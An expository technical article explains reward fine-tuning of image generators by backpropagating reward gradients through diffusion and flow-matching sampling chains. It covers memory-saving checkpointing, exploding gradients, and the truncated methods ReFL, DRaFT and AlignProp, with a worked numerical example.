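# Fine-Tuning Image Generators by Backpropagating Rewards Through the Sampling Chain

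## How image generators sample, and what a reward model adds

A text-to-image generator, such as those in the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, is a neural network that turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. These networks learn from very large collections of captioned images, but their pictures often have flaws such as the wrong number of objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, or a style few people like. Developers therefore often add a second round of training called reward fine-tuning, in which a separate function scores each generated picture and the generator is adjusted to raise the scores.

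Direct-gradient methods carry out that second round by differentiating the score. The generator makes its picture in a chain of small differentiable steps, and the scoring function is usually a differentiable network too. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the score with respect to every weight in the generator, and training moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, uses the score but not its derivative.

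### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. To make a training example, take a clean image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$$

The time $t$ runs from 0, where the image is clean, to $T$, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the time and the prompt $c$, and returns a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ at the noise that went in; $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training minimises the squared error of that guess. Nothing in this loss refers to beauty, or to what a person would choose. (The symbols follow Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, the paper that introduced the method DRaFT. Some other papers write $\alpha_t$ for the square of the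 quantity here.)

To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network repeatedly, moving backwards in time from $t = T$ to $t = 0$, until it reaches $x_0$. This sequence is called the sampling chain. Its early steps, at high $t$, act on nearly pure noise and determine the layout of the picture, while its late steps, at low $t$, determine the detail.

The first diffusion samplers added fresh noise at every step and could need a thousand steps or more. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a deterministic rule, DDIM, that gave good images 10 to 50 times faster from the same trained network. One DDIM step has two parts. First the sampler removes all the noise that the network predicts, which gives an estimate of the finished image:

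$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Then it puts most of the noise back, at a slightly lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

No new randomness enters, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the picture.

The one-step clean prediction, $\hat{x}_0$, is important for reward training because it can be used to score a picture with little compute before the chain has finished. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, compared Stable Diffusion's 50-step pictures for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field" with single-step estimates and found the estimates inaccurate at high noise. This is expected, because many different pictures could lie behind the same heavy noise, and the network's prediction is a blurry average of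 them. The estimate improves near the end of the chain, where there is little ambiguity left.

Recent generators, among them Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching instead. Here the mixture is a straight line, $x = (1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, with the noise level $\sigma$ falling from 1 to 0 during sampling. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Sampling follows the velocity in small Euler steps, the simplest numerical method for a differential equation:

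$$x_{i-1} = x_i - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\, v_\theta(x_i, \sigma_i, c)$$

A predicted velocity implies a clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = x_i - \sigma_i v_\theta$, and a noise, $\hat\epsilon = x_i + (1-\sigma_i) v_\theta$. Substituting these into the second DDIM equation, with $1-\sigma$ in place of $\alpha$, gives the Euler step. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) so treats diffusion and flow matching as one process with two noise schedules. A method for passing gradients through one sampler therefore also applies to the other, although a setting that works well with one schedule may not work well with the other.

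### Latents, guidance and LoRA

Most generators denoise a latent, a compressed representation of the image, and a separate decoder network turns the final latent into pixels. In such a model, every $x_t$ above is a latent. Reward models take pixels as input, so the reward gradient has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches the sampling chain.

Samplers also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. In classifier-free guidance the network makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler extrapolates from the second past the first:

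$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)$$

People tend to like the images that guidance produces. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, logged the choices of people using a web app and found that a guidance scale of 9 usually beat a scale of 3 on an early version of Stable Diffusion XL. Guidance requires a second network evaluation at every step, which also adds computation to the backward pass when differentiating through that step.

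Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a small trainable correction, so that a layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a correction of rank 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves a lot of optimiser memory. LoRA also lets users adjust the strength of the correction after training. Clark and colleagues multiplied it by a factor below 1 and got images partway between those of the original and fine-tuned models.

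### Reward models

A reward model $r(x, c)$ takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single score. The function need not stand for human taste: Clark and colleagues also used a differentiable version of JPEG compression, to get images that compress well, and an object detector, to get a farmers' market with no people in it. But most of the work uses models of human preference, and most of these learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two images for one prompt and picks the better, $x_w$, over the worse, $x_l$. Training then minimises

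$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)$$

which pushes the two scores apart in the right order. Only differences enter this loss. The zero point of such a score is arbitrary, and a gain of 0.1 on one reward model cannot be set against a gain of 0.1 on another.

Five reward models recur in this literature. Several start from CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space where matching pairs lie close together.

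- The LAION aesthetic predictor, from the organisation LAION, estimates how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. Its first version is a linear function of the CLIP image embedding, fitted to 5,000 rated images, and it takes no account of the prompt.
- ImageReward, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced, builds on the image-and-text network BLIP and learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
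- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on more than half a million choices by users of their app. The score is an inner product of the prompt's embedding and the image's, times a constant.
- HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, is another fine-tuned CLIP, with 798,000 choices behind it by the count of Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*. Version 2.1 followed in 2024 with better training data, according to the release note on GitHub's *HPS v2* page.
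- HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a much more capable vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and learned from 1.17 million comparisons. It predicts a mean and a spread for each score, so that doubtful pairs weigh less in training.

These scores are only rough stand-ins for human preference. On held-out choices from the Pick-a-Pic app, PickScore agreed with the user 70.5% of the time, human experts 68.0%, ImageReward 61.1%, and the aesthetic predictor 56.8%, which is also what random guessing earned under a scoring rule that gives credit for ties. The comparison favors PickScore because it was trained on choices from the same app, and the experts did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. ImageReward did better on its own makers' test, at 65.1%, but even Xu and colleagues agreed with one another on only 71.2% of pairs there.

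Reward models are also trained on a limited range of images. Ma and colleagues note that older reward models learned mostly from pictures by Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that the newest generator in the HPSv2 data is Stable Diffusion 2.0. HPSv3's data add pictures from newer generators such as FLUX, and high-quality photographs to mark the top of the quality scale.

### The objective

With a sampler and a reward model in hand, the aim of reward fine-tuning fits on one line:

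$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_T}\big[\, r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

The generator, with weights $\theta$, runs the sampling chain on a randomly drawn prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, and the resulting picture is scored. Fine-tuning looks for the weights that make the average score as high as possible, without using any target images. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, stress this contrast with ordinary fine-tuning, which collects new examples and keeps the pretraining loss. Here the examples are the generator's own samples, which change as its weights are updated.

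For a single prompt and noise, the derivative that training needs is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}$$

The right-hand factor comes from the reward model and has one entry for every number in the image, giving the direction in which that number should change. The score alone is a single number for the whole image. This extra information lets direct-gradient methods learn from far fewer samples than reinforcement learning. The left-hand factor describes how the finished image responds to the weights. It depends on every step of the chain, because every step uses the same weights, and most of the technical difficulty is in computing it.

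The objective $J$ has no term for variety or for staying close to the original model. A generator that produced a single top-scoring image for each prompt, whatever the noise, would therefore maximise $J$.

Language models do not offer this route. They write by drawing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token is a category where a pixel has a continuous value, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, observe. A tiny change in the weights shifts the odds of each token, but the token actually drawn either stays as it was or jumps to a different one. The finished text has no useful derivative with respect to the weights, so the reward's own derivative has nothing to connect to. Training on human feedback therefore usually relies on policy gradients, which make high-scoring samples more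 probable without differentiating the reward. (There are exceptions: Diffusion-LM denoises continuous word embeddings, and gradients can steer it.)

In 2023 Xu and colleagues also argued that latent diffusion models cannot supply the likelihood of a whole output, which reinforcement learning for language models requires. Other groups soon got around this by treating each denoising step as a decision with its own probability, which let them apply policy gradients to image generators. Direct gradients are thus one choice among several for images, and the case for using them depends on how much compute they take and how good the results are.

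### Early work, 2021 to 2023

Training through the sampler predates the preference models. Kim, Kwon and Ye (2021), in *DiffusionCLIP*, used it to edit photographs. Their method converts a photograph to noise with DDIM run in reverse, regenerates it in as few as 6 steps, and fine-tunes the denoiser until the result matches a text such as "angry face". The loss pushes the change from the old image to the new one to parallel, in CLIP's space, the change from "face" to "angry face". Kim and colleagues preferred this to maximising similarity with the target text, which was prone to low diversity and to adversarial images that score well with CLIP without looking right. They compared the gradient flow to training a recurrent network, because every step uses the same weights. Fine-tuning took between one and seven minutes, but each new edit needed its own fine-tuned model. According to *Towards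 Real-time Text-driven Image Manipulation with Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2023), the DiffusionCLIP team suggested updating the weights separately at each step to reduce memory use.

Watson, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality*, kept the network's weights fixed and trained the sampler's noise levels, its mixing coefficients and the times at which it calls the network. They showed that one can differentiate through a random sampler by drawing the noise separately and treating it as a constant input. To save memory, they kept the intermediate images and recomputed the network's internal values during the backward pass, a technique later papers call gradient checkpointing. On pictures of churches with 10 steps, the learned sampler reached an FID of 11.6, against 51.1 for the strongest baseline (FID measures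 the distance between generated and real image collections, and lower is better). When the training objective compared images by raw pixels instead of by a vision network's features, the samples looked steadily worse as training went on.

In March 2023 Wallace and colleagues introduced DOODL, which uses the gradient to change a third target, the starting noise $x_T$. It generates a picture, scores it, backpropagates through all 50 steps to $x_T$, adjusts the noise, and repeats. They estimated that a naive implementation would need close to a terabyte of memory, so they used an invertible sampler that reconstructs each intermediate state during the backward pass. DOODL needs no training but must run this optimisation separately for every new picture.

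Three methods from the same year gave the field its present form by sending the gradient of a reward into the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues published ReFL alongside ImageReward in April. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, and AlignProp, from Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues, followed. Each method trains one generator over many prompts, and sampling from it afterward takes no more compute than it did before training.

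## Differentiating a reward through the whole sampling chain

In its basic form, DRaFT computes the exact reward gradient. It runs every sampling step, scores the finished image, and differentiates back through all the steps. AlignProp started from the same computation. Later methods each drop or rescale part of this gradient, so the derivation below also applies to them.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

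Take the Euler sampler for flow matching, with steps numbered from $N$ (pure noise) down to 1. Write $h_i = \sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1}$ for the size of a step and $v_i$ for the velocity $v_\theta(x_i, \sigma_i, c)$ that the network predicts there:

$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i v_i$$

The weights $\theta$ affect $x_{i-1}$ in two ways. They determine the velocity at this step, and they have already influenced the latent $x_i$ from which the step starts, because the same weights produced it. Differentiation gives one term for each:

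$$\frac{d x_{i-1}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\left(I - h_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i}\right)}_{J_i}\frac{d x_i}{d\theta} \;-\; h_i\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The partial derivative $\partial v_i/\partial\theta$ holds the input $x_i$ fixed, while $dx_i/d\theta$ includes the effect of $\theta$ on $x_i$ through all earlier steps in the chain. The matrix $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the step, which describes how a small change in $x_i$ changes $x_{i-1}$.

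The starting noise does not depend on the weights, so $dx_N/d\theta = 0$. Applying the formula $N$ times then gives

$$\frac{d x_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{i-1}\; h_i\, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta}$$

Each step makes one contribution, which is multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps. The final step, $i = 1$, has no later steps, so its contribution reaches the image unchanged. In a 50-step chain, the first step's contribution is multiplied by 49 Jacobians.

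Multiplying by the derivative of the reward gives the full reward gradient for one prompt and one starting noise:

$$\nabla_\theta r = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}, \qquad g_0 = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}, \qquad g_i = J_i^{\top} g_{i-1}$$

Here $g_i$ is the derivative of the reward with respect to the latent $x_i$. The program starts with $g_0$ at the finished image and works back towards the noise, one multiplication per step. It never builds the matrices $J_i$, because automatic differentiation can compute the product $J_i^\top g_{i-1}$ directly. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512×512 image has 16,384 numbers, so a single Jacobian would have 268 million entries. *DIA* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks, writes out this recursion for DDIM. In a latent generator, computing $g_0$ already requires backpropagating the reward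 through the decoder, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists the memory and computation this takes among the drawbacks of reward gradients.

The derivation does not depend on flow matching. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues) writes the common diffusion samplers as $x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + c_t\,\epsilon$, where the sampler determines the three coefficients. The Jacobian of a step is then $a_t I + b_t\, \partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$. Any fresh noise $\epsilon$ that the sampler adds is treated as a constant, so it drops out.

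This kind of gradient, found by differentiating the sampling computation itself, is called a pathwise gradient. Its average over prompts and starting noises equals the gradient of the objective $J(\theta)$, because the weights don't affect which prompts and noises the program draws. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) accordingly classes DRaFT's full gradient as an unbiased estimator, but the gradients of individual images can still vary widely around the average.

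With two steps the sum is short enough to multiply out:

$$\frac{d x_0}{d\theta} = -h_1\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial\theta} - h_2\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial\theta} + h_1 h_2\,\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial x_1}\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial\theta}$$

The first two terms treat the steps as independent. The third, which *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the nested gradient, accounts for the earlier step's effect on the input, and hence the output, of the later one. Longer chains have many more nested terms, and a single term can multiply together up to $N-1$ network derivatives.

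Clark and colleagues compare the computation to backpropagation through time, the standard way to train a recurrent network, which also reuses its weights at every step. But a recurrent network usually reads a new input and often has a target at each step, whereas the sampler gets a single score at the end. An early denoising step therefore receives its entire training signal through the later steps.

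### A four-step example

A sampler whose "image" is a single number shows what the products of Jacobians do. Let the velocity be $a x_i + \theta$, where $a$ is fixed and $\theta$ is the only trainable weight:

$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h\,(a x_i + \theta), \qquad h = 0.25, \qquad i = 4, 3, 2, 1$$

The derivative of the velocity with respect to $\theta$ is 1, and every step has the same Jacobian, $J = 1 - ha$. With $a = -4$ this is 2, so each step doubles any disturbance. With $a = 2$ it is 0.5, and each step halves it. The contribution of a step to $dx_0/d\theta$ is $-0.25$ times one factor of $J$ for every later step:

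| Step | Later steps | Contribution, $a = -4$ | Contribution, $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i = 4$ (first) | 3 | −2.00 | −0.031 |
| $i = 3$ | 2 | −1.00 | −0.063 |
| $i = 2$ | 1 | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| $i = 1$ (last) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.250 |
| Total $dx_0/d\theta$ | | −3.75 | −0.47 |

Running the sampler confirms the first total. With $a = -4$ and $\theta = 0$, it starts at $x_4 = 1$, passes through 2, 4 and 8, and ends at 16. With $\theta = 0.01$, it ends at 15.9625. This is 0.0375 lower, or 3.75 times the change in $\theta$.

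The backward pass gives the same number. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit of $x_0$. Then $g_0 = 1$, and with $a = -4$ the recursion gives $g_1 = 2$, $g_2 = 4$ and $g_3 = 8$. The first sampling step receives a gradient eight times as large as the last step does, which is a small example of gradient explosion. With $a = 2$, the gradient shrinks to an eighth by the time it reaches the first step, and training would hardly change what that step does.

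If more steps of the same size are added, the signal keeps doubling, and after 49 doublings it is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ times its original size. But real samplers that take more steps divide the same interval, from pure noise to clean image, more finely. With $a = -4$, fifty steps of size 0.02 each multiply a disturbance by 1.08, or about 47 overall, compared with 16 for the four coarse steps. However fine the division, the total stays below $e^4$, about 55. The size of the explosion therefore depends mainly on how strongly the predicted velocity responds to the latent and how much of the interval the gradient crosses.

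In a flow-matching generator this response has a simple interpretation. Rewriting the Jacobian in terms of the one-step clean prediction, $\hat{x}_0 = x_i - \sigma_i v_i$, gives

$$J_i = \frac{\sigma_{i-1}}{\sigma_i}\, I + \frac{h_i}{\sigma_i}\, \frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_i}$$

Because the two coefficients add up to 1, a step can stretch a disturbance only if the disturbance changes the predicted image by more than it changes the latent. This is likely where a latent lies between two different pictures, so that a slight change decides whether a dog faces left or right. Where the picture has settled, the network removes most small changes to the latent as noise, so the step shrinks them. A real Jacobian stretches disturbances in some directions and shrinks them in others. Wang and colleagues point out that a chain of such factors can amplify or weaken the gradient exponentially.

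Classifier-free guidance can add to the stretching, because the factor $w$ also multiplies the difference between the derivatives of the prompted and unprompted predictions.

### Fitting the backward pass into memory

Memory was the immediate obstacle to computing the full gradient in 2023. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, the derivative with respect to $W$ is the product of the incoming gradient and $x$. The program therefore has to keep $x$, and similar intermediate values called activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer. A program that only samples can discard them right away. Differentiating the whole chain requires keeping the activations of every layer at every step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps.

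*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlignProp, reports that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, and that backpropagating through a 50-step chain would take about 1 TB. The second figure is the first multiplied by 50, which is probably too high because a program needs only one copy of the weights and the optimiser's records, however long the chain is. But even a much lower figure would exceed the memory of one GPU.

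LoRA lowered the memory estimate to about 500 GB by cutting the number of trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000. It cannot save much more because the gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach earlier steps, which requires many of their activations. After 100 epochs of training on HPSv2, the LoRA version also scored higher, at 3.30 compared with 3.09 for a version that trained the whole denoising network. Prabhudesai and colleagues report these scores at ten times the usual HPSv2 scale.

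Gradient checkpointing, which Watson and colleagues had already used to train samplers, made the largest difference, reducing the requirement from about 500 GB to 15 GB. For a reward gradient it works as follows:

1. Run the chain from noise to image. Keep the input latent of each step and discard the network's activations.
2. Score the image, and backpropagate through the reward model and the decoder to get $g_0$.
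3. Take the last step first. Feed its stored latent to the network again, which recreates the activations.
4. Backpropagate through that one step. This adds its contribution to the weight gradient and turns $g_0$ into $g_1$.
5. Discard the activations, move to the step before, and repeat until the backward pass reaches the starting noise.

The program holds the activations of only one step at a time. Fifty stored Stable Diffusion latents, at four bytes per number, take up only about 3 MB. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses the same technique to train the guidance strength at each step, describes peak memory as independent of the number of steps. Clark and colleagues needed only one extra line of code in the sampling loop to implement the technique in the JAX library.

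Recreating the activations slows training. Even without guidance, a 50-step chain needs 50 network evaluations to make the image, 50 more to recreate the activations, and 50 backward passes. Prabhudesai and colleagues said this doubles the computation in each training step, but they judged it worthwhile because training with reward gradients takes fewer steps than reinforcement learning.

They also tested an alternative, the invertible sampler EDICT, which DOODL had used to backpropagate to the starting noise. EDICT keeps two coupled latents and updates each using the other, which makes its steps reversible. It ran at half the speed of checkpointing and reached a reward of 2.95, compared with 3.30 for checkpointing. An invertible sampler has little advantage here because it saves only the few megabytes that checkpointing uses to store latents.

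Memory has remained a constraint as generators have grown. Wang and colleagues worked with the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev and call storing the activations of every step prohibitive at that size. They differentiated only a few steps per image, and still used checkpointing and split the model across 16 GPUs. Video requires even more memory. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video generator, peak memory rose from 56 GB to 75 GB when the number of differentiated steps went from one to four, about 6 GB per additional step.

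Checkpoint placement also affects memory use. A program that places checkpoints between the network's layers, rather than around each whole step, still stores some activations for every step, so its memory use still grows with the length of the chain. Wu and colleagues used checkpointing for all the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but AlignProp needed so much more memory than the others that they had to split each of its batches in two.

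### Exploding gradients in practice

Checkpointing recomputes intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them all. Apart from rounding, it gives the same gradient as storing every value, so it doesn't help if the product of Jacobians explodes.

Clark and colleagues found that the gradient does explode in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used truncated backpropagation, a shortcut that differentiates through only the final steps of the chain, and found that the gradient's norm, or overall length, grew sharply as they included more steps. Wu and colleagues later repeated the measurement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the norm rose rapidly from about 15 steps upwards.

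Exploding gradients slowed learning. Clark and colleagues trained one model with the full gradient and another with a crude approximation, the gradient of the last step alone, for 10,000 updates each. On HPSv2, the original model scored 0.2695, the full-gradient model 0.3033, and the last-step model 0.3467. The full gradient produced less than half as much improvement as the last-step gradient, although each of its updates took far more computation.

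Gradient clipping is the usual remedy for exploding gradients in recurrent networks. When the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. Clark and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000 while training on PickScore. The threshold made almost no difference with the last-step gradient, but with the full gradient, the lowest threshold improved training substantially and the highest impeded it. Even at the best threshold, the full gradient performed worse than the truncated one.

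The toy sampler suggests why. With $a = -4$, the last step supplies 0.25 of the total of 3.75, or one fifteenth. Clipping can shrink the total to any size, but the last step still supplies one fifteenth of it. In a long chain, the amplified contributions of early steps can far outweigh those of late steps, and clipping does not change the proportions. Consistent with this account, Clark and colleagues also found that once they differentiated through more than 30 steps, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the gradient of the last step alone. Training on the full gradient therefore moves the weights in a direction almost unrelated to the one the last step alone would give.

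Clark and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a gradient that was always a thousand times too large would do little harm. The damage more likely comes from gradients that vary greatly in size between images, so that a few extreme ones dominate the updates. Tight clipping limits those extremes, which would explain why it helped the full gradient but not the last-step version.

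Other groups saw the full gradient fail in different ways. When Wu and colleagues trained through all 50 steps, the reward did not rise at all, even with a clipping threshold of 0.1. In the AlignProp experiments, Prabhudesai and colleagues' model learned so fast that within two epochs it produced the same image for every prompt. The two set-ups differed in several respects, including the sampler and the learning rate, which was 50 times higher for AlignProp, and neither paper isolates the cause.

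The nested terms cause the explosion, but they also carry useful information. Liang and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev by computing the gradient along a shortened path of two large steps, which has only one nested term. They trained the earlier step through that term alone and varied its strength. At full strength, the gradient norm rose substantially and the model's final HPSv2.1 score was lower than with the term removed. At 0.3 of full strength, the final score was higher than with the term either removed or at full strength.

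## Truncated backpropagation: ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

Truncated backpropagation limits the explosion by ending the backward pass early. The program runs the whole sampling chain, but at some latent $x_K$ it applies a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged and blocks derivatives from flowing back. Everything before that point then counts as a constant, and only the last $K$ terms of the sum over steps remain:

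$$\nabla_\theta r \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i \left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}$$

This is the full gradient when $K = N$. With $K = 1$, the sum depends only on $g_0$, the derivative of the reward with respect to the finished image, and contains no Jacobian that could explode. Computing it requires the activations of only one step, so Clark and colleagues did not need gradient checkpointing.

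ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp place the stop-gradient at different points, and ReFL also scores a different image.

### ReFL

Xu and colleagues first tested their reward model, ImageReward, on unfinished images. They ran a 40-step chain from several starting noises for one prompt and scored the one-step clean prediction after each step. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and from step 30 the scores mostly separated good pictures from bad ones. A reward gradient from the last ten steps should therefore be informative even if the chain never finishes.

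One ReFL update works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt, a starting noise and a random step among the last ten.
2. Run the chain down to that step without storing activations.
3. Apply the network once more, this time with gradients, and jump straight to the clean prediction $\hat{x}_0$.
4. Decode and score $\hat{x}_0$, then backpropagate through the reward model, the decoder and that single network evaluation.

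For a flow-matching model that stops at step $i$, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta r \approx -\sigma_i \left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat{x}_0}$$

The loss is $\lambda\,\phi(r)$, averaged over prompts, where $r$ is the score, $\lambda = 0.001$, and $\phi$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Minimising this as written would lower positive scores. The ReLU presumably acts on a target minus the score, $\max(0, m - r)$, which falls as the score rises and gives no gradient once the score passes the target $m$.

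Xu and colleagues alternated each reward update with a pretraining update on captioned images from a set of 625,000 that they selected by aesthetic score. They added the pretraining updates and kept $\lambda$ small to prevent rapid overfitting to the reward. Both kinds of update used batches of 64 examples and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

The resulting model beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of human comparisons on prompts from real users. The best alternative in the study, which filtered the training data by reward without using its gradient, won 55.2%.

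Xu and colleagues chose a random step because they reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Later work by Clark and colleagues contradicts this. Their last-step model scored 0.3467 on HPSv2, slightly higher than the 0.3427 of their own ReFL implementation. My guess is that numerical precision may partly explain the conflicting results, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned in half precision and Clark and colleagues kept their trainable LoRA weights in 32-bit precision.

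### DRaFT-K and DRaFT-LV

DRaFT-K differentiates through a fixed number of steps. It always runs the full sampling chain, so the reward model scores the sampler's actual output. ReFL stops early and scores a prediction of that output, which saves some computation. In Clark and colleagues' implementation, ReFL stopped at a random step among the last 20 of 50 and needed about 40 network evaluations per image on average, compared with 50 for DRaFT.

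Most of the computation in DRaFT-1 goes into making a picture that then supplies only one gradient. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") gets more out of each picture. After the usual last-step gradient, it takes the finished latent $x_0$, applies a stop-gradient, and adds fresh noise at the level of the last step:

$$x_1 = \alpha_1 x_0 + \sigma_1 \epsilon$$

The network then denoises this copy in one step, the reward model scores the result, and the program adds the new gradient to the first. Clark and colleagues made two such copies per picture, so the program sums three gradients. Summing them partly cancels the component that depends on the particular noise.

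With two copies, DRaFT-LV trained about twice as fast as DRaFT-1, although each update took roughly 10% more computation. After 10,000 updates, it reached 0.3536 on HPSv2, the highest score in the paper's comparison.

To reduce computation, Clark and colleagues also tried computing the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels once and reusing it for the noised copies. Training became unstable and the model did not learn effectively. They suspect that the reward gradient at the original image is a poor approximation of the gradient at a re-noised and denoised copy. If so, a reward model's gradient can differ considerably between two images that look almost the same, which would help explain why averaging over copies is worthwhile.

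### AlignProp

AlignProp chooses the number of steps to backpropagate through uniformly at random between 0 and 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues had seen their model collapse to a single image when they backpropagated through every step, but they expected a short, fixed truncation to neglect the early steps. They cite work by Tallec and Ollivier on recurrent networks, in which random truncation lengths correct the bias that truncation introduces.

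Tallec and Ollivier's correction also needs a rescaling. If a step survives truncation half the time, its contribution must be doubled when it does, to keep the average correct. The AlignProp formula has no such factor. The last sampling step contributes to nearly every update, the 25th from the end to about half of them, and the first to about one in fifty. On average, AlignProp therefore weights each step's contribution to the full gradient, with weights that decrease linearly from the last step to the first. This leaves a bias, but every step gets some training signal.

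### Bias against stability

Each entry below is the value of $dx_0/d\theta$ that a method would compute for the one-number sampler from the four-step example. For AlignProp, it is the average over truncation lengths from 0 to 4.

| Method | Stop-gradient at | $a = -4$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | $x_1$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DRaFT-2 | $x_2$ | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| ReFL from the midpoint | $x_2$ | −0.50 | −0.50 |
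| AlignProp (average) | random | −1.30 | −0.31 |
| Full gradient | none | −3.75 | −0.47 |

ReFL's value is the same in both columns. At the midpoint the noise level is 0.5, so the clean prediction is $x_2 - 0.5\,(a x_2 + \theta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is −0.5 for any $a$. The later steps don't affect this derivative. The prediction can also be wrong. When $a = -4$ and the sampler starts at 1, it reaches 4 at the midpoint and ends at 16, but the one-step prediction from the midpoint is 12.

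All the truncated gradients are biased, meaning that their average differs from the true gradient of the objective no matter how many images are used. The size of the bias depends on the sampler. DRaFT-1 captures one fifteenth of the full gradient when later steps amplify early changes ($a = -4$), and more than half when later steps damp them ($a = 2$).

Truncation biases the gradient but makes it more stable. The full gradient is erratic because it contains a long product of Jacobians. DRaFT-2 includes only one of these Jacobians, and DRaFT-1 and ReFL include none. AlignProp still computes a long product for some images, and its random truncation length adds more variation. With $a = -4$, the same starting noise can give a gradient anywhere from 0 to −3.75.

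*Reward Score Matching* describes the errors of DRaFT-K and ReFL in similar terms. DRaFT-K uses the reward of the finished image for the last $K$ steps and gives no guidance to earlier steps. ReFL relies on the one-step prediction, which is severely biased at high noise. This is another reason to apply ReFL near the end of the chain.

A biased gradient can still be useful, because a small update raises the reward as long as it has a positive component along the true gradient. The last-step gradient is nearly at right angles to the gradients backpropagated through the most steps, so the overlap is small. But those gradients are so large that even a small overlap can change the reward substantially. Nothing guarantees that the overlap is positive, though the rising scores are evidence that it usually is.

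Clark and colleagues also tried to train every step without a long backward pass. They used deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the final reward from an intermediate latent. The critic's gradient then updates the generator at each step. This avoided the bias of truncation, but the critic predicted poorly at high noise, and the method beat the full gradient but not the truncated versions.

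### Why training the last step changes the whole image

DRaFT-1 computes a gradient only for the final denoising step, which can make only small changes to an almost finished image. The fine-tuned models still produce clearly different images because every step uses the same weights, so the update affects all of them.

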